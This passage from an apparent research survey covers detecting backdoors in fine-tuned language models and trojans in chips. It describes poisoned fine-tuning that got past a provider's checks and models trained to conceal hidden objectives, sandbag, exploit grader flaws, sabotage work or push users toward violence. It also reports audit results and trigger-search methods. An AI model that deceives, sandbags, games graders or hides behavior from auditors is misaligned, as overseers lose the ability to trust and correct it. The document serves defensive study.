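The theorem also doesn't cover every backdoor implanted through poisoned data. It requires that information about the trigger rule enter only through the labels, and that training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later operates. Customers choose both the inputs and the answers in their files, so some possible datasets fall outside the proof. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack exploits this gap to make a rule cryptographically hard to recover, but the theorem doesn't rule out such an attack.

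### What theory can and cannot settle

If a model's maker controlled the weights, passing a practical number of test prompts cannot guarantee that the model has no backdoor. If a customer supplied only data, Kaneko's theorem removes one reason for pessimism about detection, but nobody has proved that an efficient method will detect every backdoor installed this way. The distinction matters most for open-weight models from third parties, because someone who handled the model earlier could have set the weights directly.

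The theorems are much less informative about how long a check would take in practice. A proof that an algorithm is efficient describes how its running time grows with the size of the problem, not how long a provider would need to check one 8-billion-parameter model. Several of the proofs also concern functions with yes-or-no outputs, whereas a language model writes text that a scorer has to interpret. Except for the 2026 result on statistical undetectability, the impossibility proofs about reading a model's weights depend on cryptographic assumptions that are widely believed but unproven.

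A provider that does not know the trigger cannot calculate p and q from theory, because they depend on the particular trigger, the payload, the provider's prompts and the scorer. Researchers can estimate them only by building models with known backdoors and running the tests on those models.

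## Experiments that sample a model's answers

To measure how often a test catches backdoors, researchers have to build some models with backdoors and some without, then run the test on both. Egler and colleagues did this with OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which makes their experiment the closest public equivalent of a provider's release check. On a standard list of harmful requests, their backdoored model behaved almost the same as clean ones. Once an auditor had found the trigger in the training data and added it to the same requests, the backdoored model gave harmful answers to 40% of them.

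### Eight malicious models and five benign ones

Egler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on thirteen datasets, eight of them malicious. Two of the malicious models misbehave when they receive a particular system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages), and two others misbehave when requests arrive in encoded text. One was trained on a dataset in which only 1% of the examples are malicious. Two more are the insecure-code models described earlier, one of which has a trigger. The last was trained on number sequences that were written by a misaligned model and contain nothing visibly harmful.

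The five benign models learned from general instructions, helpful conversations, data on proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The last two datasets are useful tests of a detector because they look odd but have innocent purposes.

All eight malicious models got past OpenAI's defenses at the time. So at least one model with a working backdoor passed a real provider's checks in 2025, but one model is too few to estimate a detection rate, and OpenAI may have changed its tests since. Screening the data would not have helped much either. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the malicious datasets. The two with the most flags both included ordinary conversations from a public dataset, and the tool flagged 10.75% of the examples in that public dataset. In the dataset that was 1% malicious, the tool flagged none of the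 malicious examples.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Depending on the experiment, it could use some or all of these tools:

- reading training examples one at a time
- getting a summary of the whole training file, with suspicious examples quoted, from a smaller model
- putting the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model
- running HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, including illegal activity, physical harm and malware
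- running HEx-PHI with a chosen system prompt, or with text added to every request
- writing and running computer code, mainly to encode and decode text

HEx-PHI tests a model across categories of harm, and a separate model judges whether each answer is harmful. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of benign ones per set. Each audit ended in a risk score from 0 to 10.

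### The same requests with and without the trigger

The backdoored model's training data came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues' study of models trained on insecure code. About half of the dataset's 12,000 examples contain a fixed marker, and only those examples teach the bad behavior. Although the examples are all about code, the marker also triggers harmful answers about violence, fraud and other subjects.

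In one audit, the model gave harmful answers to 6.33% of the benchmark's requests as written. When the agent put the marker in front of every request, the figure rose to 40.33%. Single audits of most of the other models gave similar figures, although a second run could produce slightly different ones.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers, benchmark as written | Harmful answers, with the special condition |
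|---|---|---|
| Malicious: insecure code behind a trigger | 6.33% | 40.33% |
| Malicious: system prompt, first model | 10% | 84% |
| Malicious: system prompt, second model | 0.67% | 31.33% |
| Malicious: 1% bad data in a benign dataset | 2.33% | 51% |
| Malicious: encoded text, one of two models | 14.33% | 34.67% |
| Malicious: insecure code, no trigger | 11% | none needed |
| Benign: general instructions | 7.33% | none |
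| Benign: Kashmiri text | 7% | none |
| Benign: helpful conversations | 2.33% | none |
| Benign: insecure code for teaching | 1.67% | none |

A provider that blocked every model giving harmful answers to more than 8% of the requests would stop three of these six malicious models and none of the four benign ones, but the backdoored model would pass. To block it too, the provider would need a threshold below 6.33%, which would also block two of the four benign models. On a benchmark of this size, the benign model trained on general instructions gave only about three more harmful answers than the backdoored model.

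Comparing models with the same base might work better. The backdoored model and the two benign models that scored 2.33% and 1.67% all started from GPT-4o. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the backdoored model and these two in 330 answers, so the backdoor may have slightly affected ordinary behavior. But two benign models are too few to show how much benign fine-tunes of GPT-4o normally vary.

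With the trigger present, about 40% of this model's answers were harmful, so q, the chance that the scoring flags a triggered answer, is about 0.4. About 21 of the model's 330 answers in the test are harmful for reasons unrelated to the trigger. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in a thousand, it would add about a tenth of a harmful answer on average, which is too small an increase for any threshold to detect.

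A person reading the answers might do better than a threshold. In the audit of the model trained on general instructions, most of the answers the judge counted as harmful were borderline, such as stock predictions and political messages. A reader would notice working bomb instructions among these, even though the judge would count them as one harmful answer, the same as a stock prediction.

### What the auditor gained from each tool

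The agent's results with different tools show which information mattered. The table gives the detection rate at thresholds that allow 0% and 1% false positives.

| Tools | Detection rate, no false positives | Detection rate, 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Questions only | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
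| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adjustable benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, plus data summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 0.811 |
| All tools, including code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

An agent that could only ask questions had no information about what to ask, and it did little better than chance, which would catch 1% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The benchmark alone caught 19.4%, presumably because some of the malicious models misbehave even on plain requests.

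In the backdoored dataset, the marker appears in about half of the examples, so five examples picked at random have a 97% chance of including it at least once. The agent noticed the marker while reading the training data, guessed that it switched the behavior on, and reran the benchmark with the marker in front of each request. Its final report identified the exact string and compared the model's behavior with and without it.

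When the agent had the data, the questions and the benchmark but could only run the benchmark as written, it caught 1.9% of malicious jobs with no false positives. It caught 45.3% when it could adjust the requests to match what it had read. The harmful requests were the same in both cases.

A small amount of malicious data is harder to find this way. The agent saw one example per step, and its audits lasted around 20 steps. In the dataset with 10 malicious examples among 1,000, 20 random examples have an 18% chance of including at least one. The summaries helped because a smaller model read the whole file in batches of 100 to produce them. Adding them to the data and questions raised the detection rate from 20.3% to 43.7% at a 1% false positive rate.

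The headline detection rate of 56.2% is unreliable because the scores are whole numbers and there were only 100 benign audits. One or two high scores for benign models can force the threshold up a whole point and lose most of the detections. An agent with the same tools except the ability to run code caught only 4.2% at the same false positive rate, although its AUROC was the same and it caught 59.5% when the threshold allowed 5% false positives. Running code is unlikely to make that much difference.

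The 56.2% is also an average over all eight malicious models, and the backdoored one received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude had probably seen documents about such models during its own training. The trigger was conspicuous, and the agent might do worse if the trigger were an ordinary phrase that appeared in only a small share of the examples.

### False alarms

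Some benign models received high scores for reasons a human reviewer might share. The agent treated the data on proteins and disease as false medical information. In one audit, it gave the model trained on teaching examples a risk score of 6 because the model wrote insecure code even when nobody asked for it. In another audit, the Kashmiri model scored 4 because it responded to dangerous requests in Kashmiri instead of refusing them, although the responses were mostly gibberish.

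A persistent auditor can also cause the behavior it is looking for. The agent got a list of ways to destroy property from the model trained on general instructions, though the base model had refused the same request. Egler and colleagues count this as a limitation of the whole approach, because a strong enough auditor can push a benign model into misbehaving and then report it as dangerous.

Pooling audits reduced false alarms. Ten agents audited the same job separately, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. With only the training data and questions, the pooled audits caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for single audits. If the pooled audits tested benign models 100 times, as the single audits did, zero false alarms is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The benign audits also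 used only five models, so they cover little of the variety among honest customers.

The earlier example, in which 10 of 10,000 jobs were malicious, is one case of a general formula. Let m be the share of malicious jobs, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

md / (md + (1 − m)f)

When d is 56.2% and f is 1%, this gives the earlier result of about 5% if one job in 1,000 is malicious. The result rises to about 36% if one job in 100 is malicious and falls to about 0.6% if one in 10,000 is.

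If one job in 1,000 is malicious and a check catches about half of the malicious jobs, its false positive rate would need to be about one in 2,000 for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would require auditing about 6,000 different clean fine-tunes with no false alarms.

This is a strong argument against blocking customers automatically, but a weaker one against using the agent to choose jobs for human review. In the earlier example, reviewers would examine only about 106 of the 10,000 jobs. An audit with the training data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tuning job in the experiment.

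The results depend on which model is the auditor. With the data and questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of malicious jobs at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model, correctly gave benign jobs low scores but could not get the malicious models to misbehave. A more capable auditor may therefore detect more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

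### Hidden behaviors that survive safety training

A provider may not be able to remove an undetected backdoor by giving every fine-tuned model another round of safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied safety training, and the backdoors persisted. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that produce bad behavior and train the model to respond well to them, could hide a backdoor instead of removing it.

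The result also affects how to interpret a harm-category test. If a model passes after extra safety training, the training may have changed only its answers to the kinds of requests the developers already had.

### When auditors know that something is hidden

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers could detect a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to exploit flaws in the automated grader used in its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, the grader favored answers that recommended a film, so the model added recommendations where they didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

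Differences in skill or luck could explain the result, since it comes from only four teams and one model, but later work with AI agents supports it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with access to the training data and to tools for inspecting the model's internal workings won the game 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the internals were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

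Questioning a model can fail almost completely once the model has learned to conceal its behavior. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the auditing game on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Before they trained the model to conceal its objective, an automated questioner could get it to admit the objective. After that training, the rate of admissions in 100 attempts fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the objective.

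The model in this game shows its odd habits in many ordinary conversations, so it is not backdoored in the strict sense. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviors, some constant and others conditional. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer and smaller model than Claude Sonnet 4, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

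The investigator reliably found behaviors that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It rarely identified a model that gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. This behavior works like a backdoor, with the user's stated employer as the trigger. The investigator also struggled with models that become skeptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, succeeding in only 1 of 16 runs on one version. With extra tools, including some that search for the triggering condition, it found both behaviors in most runs on some versions of these models.

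These success rates are not comparable with the 56.2% from the fine-tuning audits, because the investigator got ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behavior. A provider first has to decide whether a model has a hidden behavior at all.

### When some of the models are innocent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a harder game that included benign models. The other models were sandbagging, which means they hid their abilities during tests. They performed below their real level unless a password appeared in the input. The password is the trigger, although it restores an ability instead of causing harm.

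The auditors received five models, two sandbagging and three benign, along with a weaker model known to be benign. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read answers, try different prompts and measure activations. They identified one sandbagging model, missed the other, and wrongly classified all three benign models as sandbagging.

In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further on up to 16 correct answers. They classified two of the five models correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct on average.

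Further training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved the benign models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This method also relies on knowing which ability to train, and a provider looking for an unknown payload would not know that.

Many of the mistakes came from odd habits, such as using double negatives, that the opposing team had given the models to confuse the auditors. A provider would face a similar problem without any deception, because honest customers' models have odd habits too. Taylor and colleagues do not estimate a detection rate from their games, which involved only ten models and one team of auditors.

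Auditors have done well when the hidden behavior was obvious and their tests covered the situations that triggered it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly behaved normally in other settings and were not trained to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each of five models, these three and two benign ones. Samuel Bowman, who also reviews the results of Anthropic's real audits, reviewed these results without knowing which model was which and identified all five correctly within two hours.

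The automated auditor's report and average scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also sabotaged tasks in some conversations, and the auditor had usually flagged those conversations individually. But averaging thousands of conversations, many with milder problems, obscured the evidence. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A provider could likewise have someone read the worst answers from models that pass its harm-category test.

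The experiment favored the auditors in one respect, because the sabotage depended on the kind of work the model was doing and Anthropic's tests contained plenty of similar coding work. This made p in the sampling formula fairly high. It would be lower if the trigger were a secret marker.

### When the auditor knows part of the secret

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave auditors different amounts of information to test how much they needed to know before questioning worked. The researchers fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models of three sizes to favor a particular politician. If a user holds extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaves normally. The trigger is therefore a situation rather than a fixed phrase.

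The behavior appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet it, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of questioning the models, including asking directly and writing the start of the answer for the model to continue. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and amount of information given to the auditor. No answer revealed the behavior when the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or only that they can have secret loyalties. There were still no revealing answers when the auditor also knew what kind of situation activates the behavior but not which politician it favors.

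Knowing the politician helped a little. The best result was 17% (5 of 30 answers), from asking the medium-sized model directly. With 30 answers per method, the difference between that and the 10% for the other two sizes means very little. The zeros are more informative because they recur across all the methods and models.

When the auditor knew both the politician and the situation, automated test conversations brought out the behavior in 40% to 50% of audits, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of audits before any fine-tuning, so an auditor without the base model for comparison could easily have blamed the fine-tuning for something the model already did.

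For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase as its trigger and a statement of love for the politician as its payload. The trigger eventually produced the payload every time. At one point in training, 21% of inputs without the phrase also produced it, though this later fell to 1%. A test that doesn't contain the trigger could catch a backdoor through such misfires. If ordinary requests set it off 1% of the time, 330 of them would have a 96% chance of producing the payload at least once, though the scoring would probably not flag a declaration of love for a politician.

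Reading the training data was more productive than questioning the models trained on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations it gave the top rating were malicious. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three. Questioning the models found nothing unless the auditor knew the politician, and even then no method succeeded more than 3.3% of the time.

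Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but a provider that followed this rule would probably investigate many honest customers. In each dataset, two of the top-rated conversations were benign, so an honest customer who uploaded similar conversations would probably have about two flagged in every hundred. A provider could use these flags to decide what to examine next, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it found the marker in Betley's data and tested it, but a flag would not prove that there is a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger, like Egler and colleagues, expect that a capable attacker could hide a backdoor in training data so that a model reading the data would miss it.

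The 2026 experiments used newer auditors than Egler and colleagues did, but they also tested different models and defined success differently. They therefore do not show how much of the 56.2% figure is due to the limits of Claude Sonnet 4 and how much to the difficulty of the task.

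## How chip testers generate inputs to set off rare triggers

Chip testers also have to set off unknown triggers, but they usually have the circuit's design. They can use it to work out which conditions inside the chip are rare, then construct inputs that produce those conditions. In several experiments, published methods set off more than 90% of the test triggers. However, researchers usually choose those triggers using the same assumptions they used to build the methods.

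### Why factory tests miss trojans

A digital chip consists of logic gates connected by wires, which engineers call nets. Each net carries a 0 or a 1. To test the chip, a tester applies a pattern of 0s and 1s, called a test input, and compares the chip's outputs with the correct ones.

A factory test exposes a manufacturing fault, such as a net stuck at 0, by using an input that should set the net to 1 and makes the difference show at an output. One input can check many nets, so the test can be short. But a trojan's trigger may need several rare nets to take their rare values at once, and a factory test produces that combination only by chance.

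In *MERO* (2009), Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues simulated factory-style inputs on eight standard research circuits containing randomly chosen trojans. The inputs set off 74.6% of the triggers made from two rare nets, but only 19.7% of those made from four.

In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* (2023), Jayasena and Mishra define a net's rareness as the probability of its less likely value, 0 or 1. A net that is 0 for 10% of a simulation has a rareness of 0.1, and 0 is its rare value. Ordinary circuits contain many such nets. For example, a four-input AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, which happens on average once in 16 times if the inputs are random.

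Suppose a trigger goes off only when four nets all take their rare values, and each net does so on one random input in ten. If the nets are independent, a random input has a 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, chance of setting off the trigger. A tester then needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of a hit, by the sampling formula used earlier for prompts. That many inputs are easy to simulate, but a trigger with eight such nets needs about 300 million, and one with twelve needs about 3 trillion.

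Nets in a real circuit often depend on some of the same inputs, so their values are not independent. Two rare nets may nearly always take their rare values together, or never do so. Researchers therefore check each test trigger and discard any that no input could set off.

The tester also doesn't know which nets the trigger uses. *DETERRENT* (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a circuit with 150 rare nets, which form about 20 million combinations of four. Constructing a separate input for each combination would take too long, but a single input can set off many possible triggers at once.

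### Activating every rare net many times

MERO, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, tries to make each rare net take its rare value at least N times. If it does this often enough, the nets in a trigger should sometimes take their rare values together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the circuit on 100,000 random inputs and list the rare nets. In the main experiments, these were nets with a rareness of at most 0.2.
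2. Rank the inputs by how many rare nets they activate, meaning how many they set to their rare values.
3. Starting with the best input, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that activates more rare nets.
4. Add the altered input to the test set if it activates a net that has not yet reached N activations. Stop when every rare net has reached N.

Chakraborty and colleagues used N = 1,000 for most experiments. They also derived how often the test set should activate a whole trigger of q independent nets:

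S = c · N · p₂ · p₃ · … · p_q

Here S is the expected number of activations, p₂ to p_q are the chances that each net after the first takes its rare value, and c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. If c = 1 and each chance is 0.1, S is 1,000 × 0.1³, or 1, for a trigger with four nets and 0.0001 for one with eight. Real circuits don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why MERO should do much worse on triggers with more nets.

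On the four-net triggers, MERO's average trigger coverage (the share of test triggers that the inputs set off) was 93.5%. The 100,000 random inputs averaged 88.7% and beat MERO on two of the eight circuits. These triggers were not very rare, since four independent nets that each take their rare value with probability 0.2 would all do so at once in about one of every 625 random inputs. MERO's main advantage was a shorter test, which averaged 14,534 inputs in the experiment with two-net triggers.

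MERO did badly in later experiments with harder triggers. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, built triggers from eight nets with a rareness of at most 0.1. On one circuit, c7552, MERO's coverage was 5.6%, compared with 95% in the original four-net experiment. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks*, put MERO's limit at triggers with a probability below one in a million.

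One reason is that MERO starts from random inputs and changes them one bit at a time. If no random input comes close to activating a very rare net, flipping single bits seldom helps. Lyu and Mishra found that MERO activated some nets far more than the target of 1,000 times and the rarest ones almost never. In another circuit, c5315, every rare net reached the target, but MERO still set off only 50.6% of the triggers.

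### Finding nets that one input can activate together

Lyu and Mishra's method, TARMAC, searches directly for large groups of rare nets that a single input can activate. It uses a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists.

Each time TARMAC considers another net, it has the solver check the whole group, because nets that can be activated in pairs can't always be activated all at once. Suppose that net A takes its rare value only if input x₄ is 0, net B only if input x₃ is 0, and net D only if x₃ and x₄ differ. For any two of these nets, some input activates both, but no input activates all three.

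The method picks a rare net at random, then tries adding others at random until no more can be added. The solver then produces an input that activates the whole group, which also sets off every trigger whose nets all belong to the group. With a group of 200 nets, for example, one input sets off about 55 trillion possible eight-net triggers.

Lyu and Mishra prove that one input for each group that cannot be enlarged is enough to set off every possible trigger made from the listed nets, and that no shorter test set could do so. But the number of such groups can grow exponentially with the number of rare nets. TARMAC samples the groups instead of listing them all, so it is practical for larger circuits but no longer guaranteed to set off every trigger.

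The experiment covered nine circuits, including a memory controller and a small processor called MIPS, with 1,000 eight-net triggers in each. TARMAC set off an average of 93.1% of the triggers, with a low of 66.5% on the circuit c7552. MERO averaged 30.7% with the same number of inputs, and a much larger set of random inputs averaged 13.4%. On MIPS, where the rare nets had a rareness of at most 0.005, TARMAC set off 95.6% of the triggers with 25,042 inputs, and MERO set off 0.2%. Generating TARMAC's inputs for MIPS took more than five hours on one processor thread and about six and a half minutes on 64.

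Random inputs set off every trigger in one circuit, s35932, and their average comes mostly from that circuit. Without it, they set off about 2.5% of triggers on average. Many rare nets in s35932 take their rare values together, so a calculation that treats the nets as independent can be wrong by a very large factor. That calculation gives 100,000 random inputs at most about a 0.1% chance of setting off any particular trigger.

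### Learning which groups to choose

DETERRENT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to make choices that increase a numerical reward. The program starts with one rare net and adds others. If a new net is compatible with the group, the reward is the square of the group's new size, which strongly favors large groups. Otherwise, the reward is zero. After training, the method takes the largest distinct groups, and a solver produces one input for each.

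A simple version reached only about 70% coverage on MIPS after 12 hours of training. Gohil and colleagues then calculated in advance which pairs of nets were incompatible, so that the program would not spend time on choices already ruled out. The final version reached 97% coverage with 1,304 inputs, while TARMAC used 25,000 to reach 100%.

The tests used 100 four-net triggers in each circuit. On the four circuits in the main comparison, DETERRENT set off an average of 95.75% of the triggers, TARMAC 83.5%, and a commercial generator of factory tests 10%. Factory-style inputs had also done poorly in 2009.

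| Method | Results from | Test triggers | Average trigger coverage | Average number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERO | Chakraborty and colleagues | Four nets, 8 circuits | 93.5% | 14,534 (two-net experiment) |
| MERO | Lyu and Mishra | Eight nets, 9 circuits | 30.7% | 19,697 |
| TARMAC | Lyu and Mishra | Eight nets, 9 circuits | 93.1% | 19,697 |
| TARMAC | Gohil and colleagues | Four nets, 4 circuits | 83.5% | 6,484 |
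| DETERRENT | Gohil and colleagues | Four nets, 4 circuits | 95.75% | 2,400 |

Gohil and colleagues report that DETERRENT needs 169 times fewer inputs on average, but two circuits account for nearly all of that average. DETERRENT needed 8 inputs instead of 5,306 on c2670, and 6 instead of 3,083 on s35932. On the other five circuits, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to about fivefold. Across all seven, the total fell by about half, from 48,188 inputs to 25,402.

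The comparison may also understate TARMAC's performance. Gohil and colleagues wrote their own version of TARMAC, which set off 61% of the four-net triggers in c5315. Lyu and Mishra had reported setting off 98.8% of eight-net triggers in the same circuit with only slightly more inputs, although larger triggers should be harder to set off. The difference could come from the software, the choice of triggers or the version of the circuit.

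### Getting the payload to an output

To detect a trojan, a test must set off the trigger, and the payload must then change an output that the tester observes. Suppose the payload flips a net from 0 to 1, and that net feeds an AND gate whose other input is 0. The gate still outputs 0, so the error goes no further along that path.

Test inputs can set off many more trojans than they expose. With four-net triggers, MERO's inputs set off 93.5% of the trojans but changed an observed output for only 82.8%. Random inputs on c2670 set off 92.6% but changed an observed output for only 30.3%. TARMAC's and DETERRENT's main results count activated triggers, so their detection rates could be considerably lower.

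Testers can improve the odds of detecting a trojan by choosing inputs that make more nets observable, or by building extra observation points into the chip. On one small circuit, Chakraborty and colleagues raised the share of trojans detected by about 6.5% with the first approach and about 4% with five observation points. *AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a reinforcement-learning method that includes a reward for activating rare nets that are easy to control and observe.

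Chen and colleagues assume that the tester knows the correct output for every input and can see the chip's actual output. If so, a clean chip never fails, which is why Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) say in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that such tests produce no false positives. A manufacturing fault could also cause a wrong output, but the tester would have good reason to reject that chip anyway. The tests cannot catch a payload that leaves the outputs unchanged, such as one that only increases power use. Testers would have to find that kind of payload by physical measurement.

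### Triggers that count events

Some triggers depend on past inputs. A trojan might contain a counter that advances whenever a rare condition occurs and activates the payload when it reaches a set value. If the condition occurs in 1 of 10,000 random inputs and the counter must reach 32, the tester needs 320,000 inputs on average instead of 10,000.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested counters with up to 32 states on three circuits, using conditions made from two rare nets. MERO's average trigger coverage fell from 98.6% without a counter to 92.6% with 32 states, while coverage from random inputs fell from 98.1% to 82.3%. The drops were much larger on s15850, where MERO's coverage fell from 95.9% to 79.8% and coverage from random inputs fell from 94.2% to 48.6%. The two-net conditions were fairly common, and rarer ones would make counting triggers much harder to set off.

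The TARMAC and DETERRENT experiments assume that the tester can load any value into the chip's registers, the small memories that hold its current state. The tester can then treat each input separately and largely avoid working through long sequences of inputs to reach a particular state. AdaTest can search over sequences by "unrolling" the circuit, which means copying its logic for each time step and connecting the copies, but the circuit to be searched grows with every step.

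### Testing a processor without its design

A buyer of a finished processor usually has its manual but not its design, so in *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) use an open-source processor as a stand-in. They run ordinary programs on it in simulation, find signals that seldom change, and trace each back to the instructions that affect it. The language model GPT-4.1 mini describes the corresponding event, such as a misaligned memory access, and writes a program to cause it. If the program fails to compile or doesn't cause the event, the model gets the error and tries again.

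Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two processor designs that had not been used to generate them. On Marocchino, which uses the same instruction set as the stand-in, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83%. On PicoRV32, which uses a similar instruction set, they caused 86 of 101, or 85%. This is good evidence that tests generated for one processor can reach rare conditions in another.

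These figures are not comparable with those for TARMAC or DETERRENT, because each event counts as a whole trigger. When Hasan and colleagues required several events for a trigger, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode them and do arithmetic. Some of these combinations were much more common than others. The researchers also left out signals in the stand-in that never changed while the ordinary programs ran, which may have excluded some of the rarest conditions.

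They could count events because both target processors are open source and can be simulated. A buyer with a sealed chip could run the same programs but would see only the outputs, and would need another way to know whether they were correct.

### How researchers choose the test trojans

Most of these experiments draw triggers at random from the same list of rare nets that the method uses to generate inputs, so a coverage of 95% applies only to triggers chosen this way. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that ordinary tests would find triggers made from more common nets, and Gohil and colleagues say it is standard in the field to assume that triggers use rare nets.

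Lyu and Mishra tried TARMAC's inputs on nine trojans from TrustHub, a public collection, and set off eight of them. One of the eight had a trigger with 14 nets, five of which were not on TARMAC's list. This suggests that the method can work even when its list omits some of a trigger's nets. Nine trojans are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

Sarihi and colleagues tested DETERRENT's inputs on trojans placed by their own program, which used different criteria. DETERRENT's inputs detected fewer trojans than those from their own detection method on all four circuits they compared. The gap was largest on c2670 and c5315, where Gohil and colleagues had reported trigger coverage of 100% and 99%. The comparison may favor Sarihi and colleagues' method because they developed both it and the program that placed the trojans. It also counts detected trojans instead of activated triggers,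 so some of the gap may come from payloads that never reached an output.

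## Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger search means running a model to find or reconstruct its trigger. Entrants in a 2023 competition could make a model produce its known payloads almost every time, but they could not recover the triggers. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that found working triggers in 36 of 41 backdoored models. It succeeded largely because those models tended to repeat the text used to train the backdoor into them.

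### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Its organizers implanted 1,000 backdoors in each of two open Pythia models, which had 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The backdoors used 100 payloads, each with ten triggers. In one, a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a Linux command.

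*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants received all 100 payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the organizers implanted the backdoors. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 payloads.

The organizers gave each entry two scores between 0 and 1. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when it received a submitted trigger. The second, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the real ones. Both used BLEU, a standard measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. If Yᵢ is the set of real triggers for payload i and Xᵢ is the set of submitted ones, then

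Recallᵢ = (1/|Yᵢ|) · Σ max BLEU(x, y)

The sum runs over the real triggers y, and the maximum over the submitted triggers x. The score is the average of ten similarities, each between a real trigger and the submitted string most similar to it.

The winning entry for the smaller model scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because they share some words with the real triggers by chance. The five other methods that Maloyan and colleagues compared scored below that range, at 0.077 to 0.131.

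Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe the winning method in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Their program starts with a string of tokens, uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would make the payload more likely, tries a sample of them and keeps the best. In their own runs, this eventually produced every payload, but the strings it found were not the organizers' triggers. Even when the team started the program at a real trigger, it moved to a different string about two-thirds of the time, because the new string made the payload even more likely.

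A string that produces a payload is weak evidence of a backdoor. In another part of the competition, the same team used the same kind of program to make Llama 2 models with no planted backdoors produce chosen phrases. The program also needs a target payload, which a provider checking a customer's model doesn't have.

Straznickas and colleagues similarly note that real investigators would usually lack the list of payloads, the sample triggers and the original model. A fine-tuning provider does have the original model, at least when the customer starts from one of the provider's own. They also expected detecting a backdoor to be much easier than recovering its exact trigger, but the competition did not test detection.

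### Three signatures of a backdoored model

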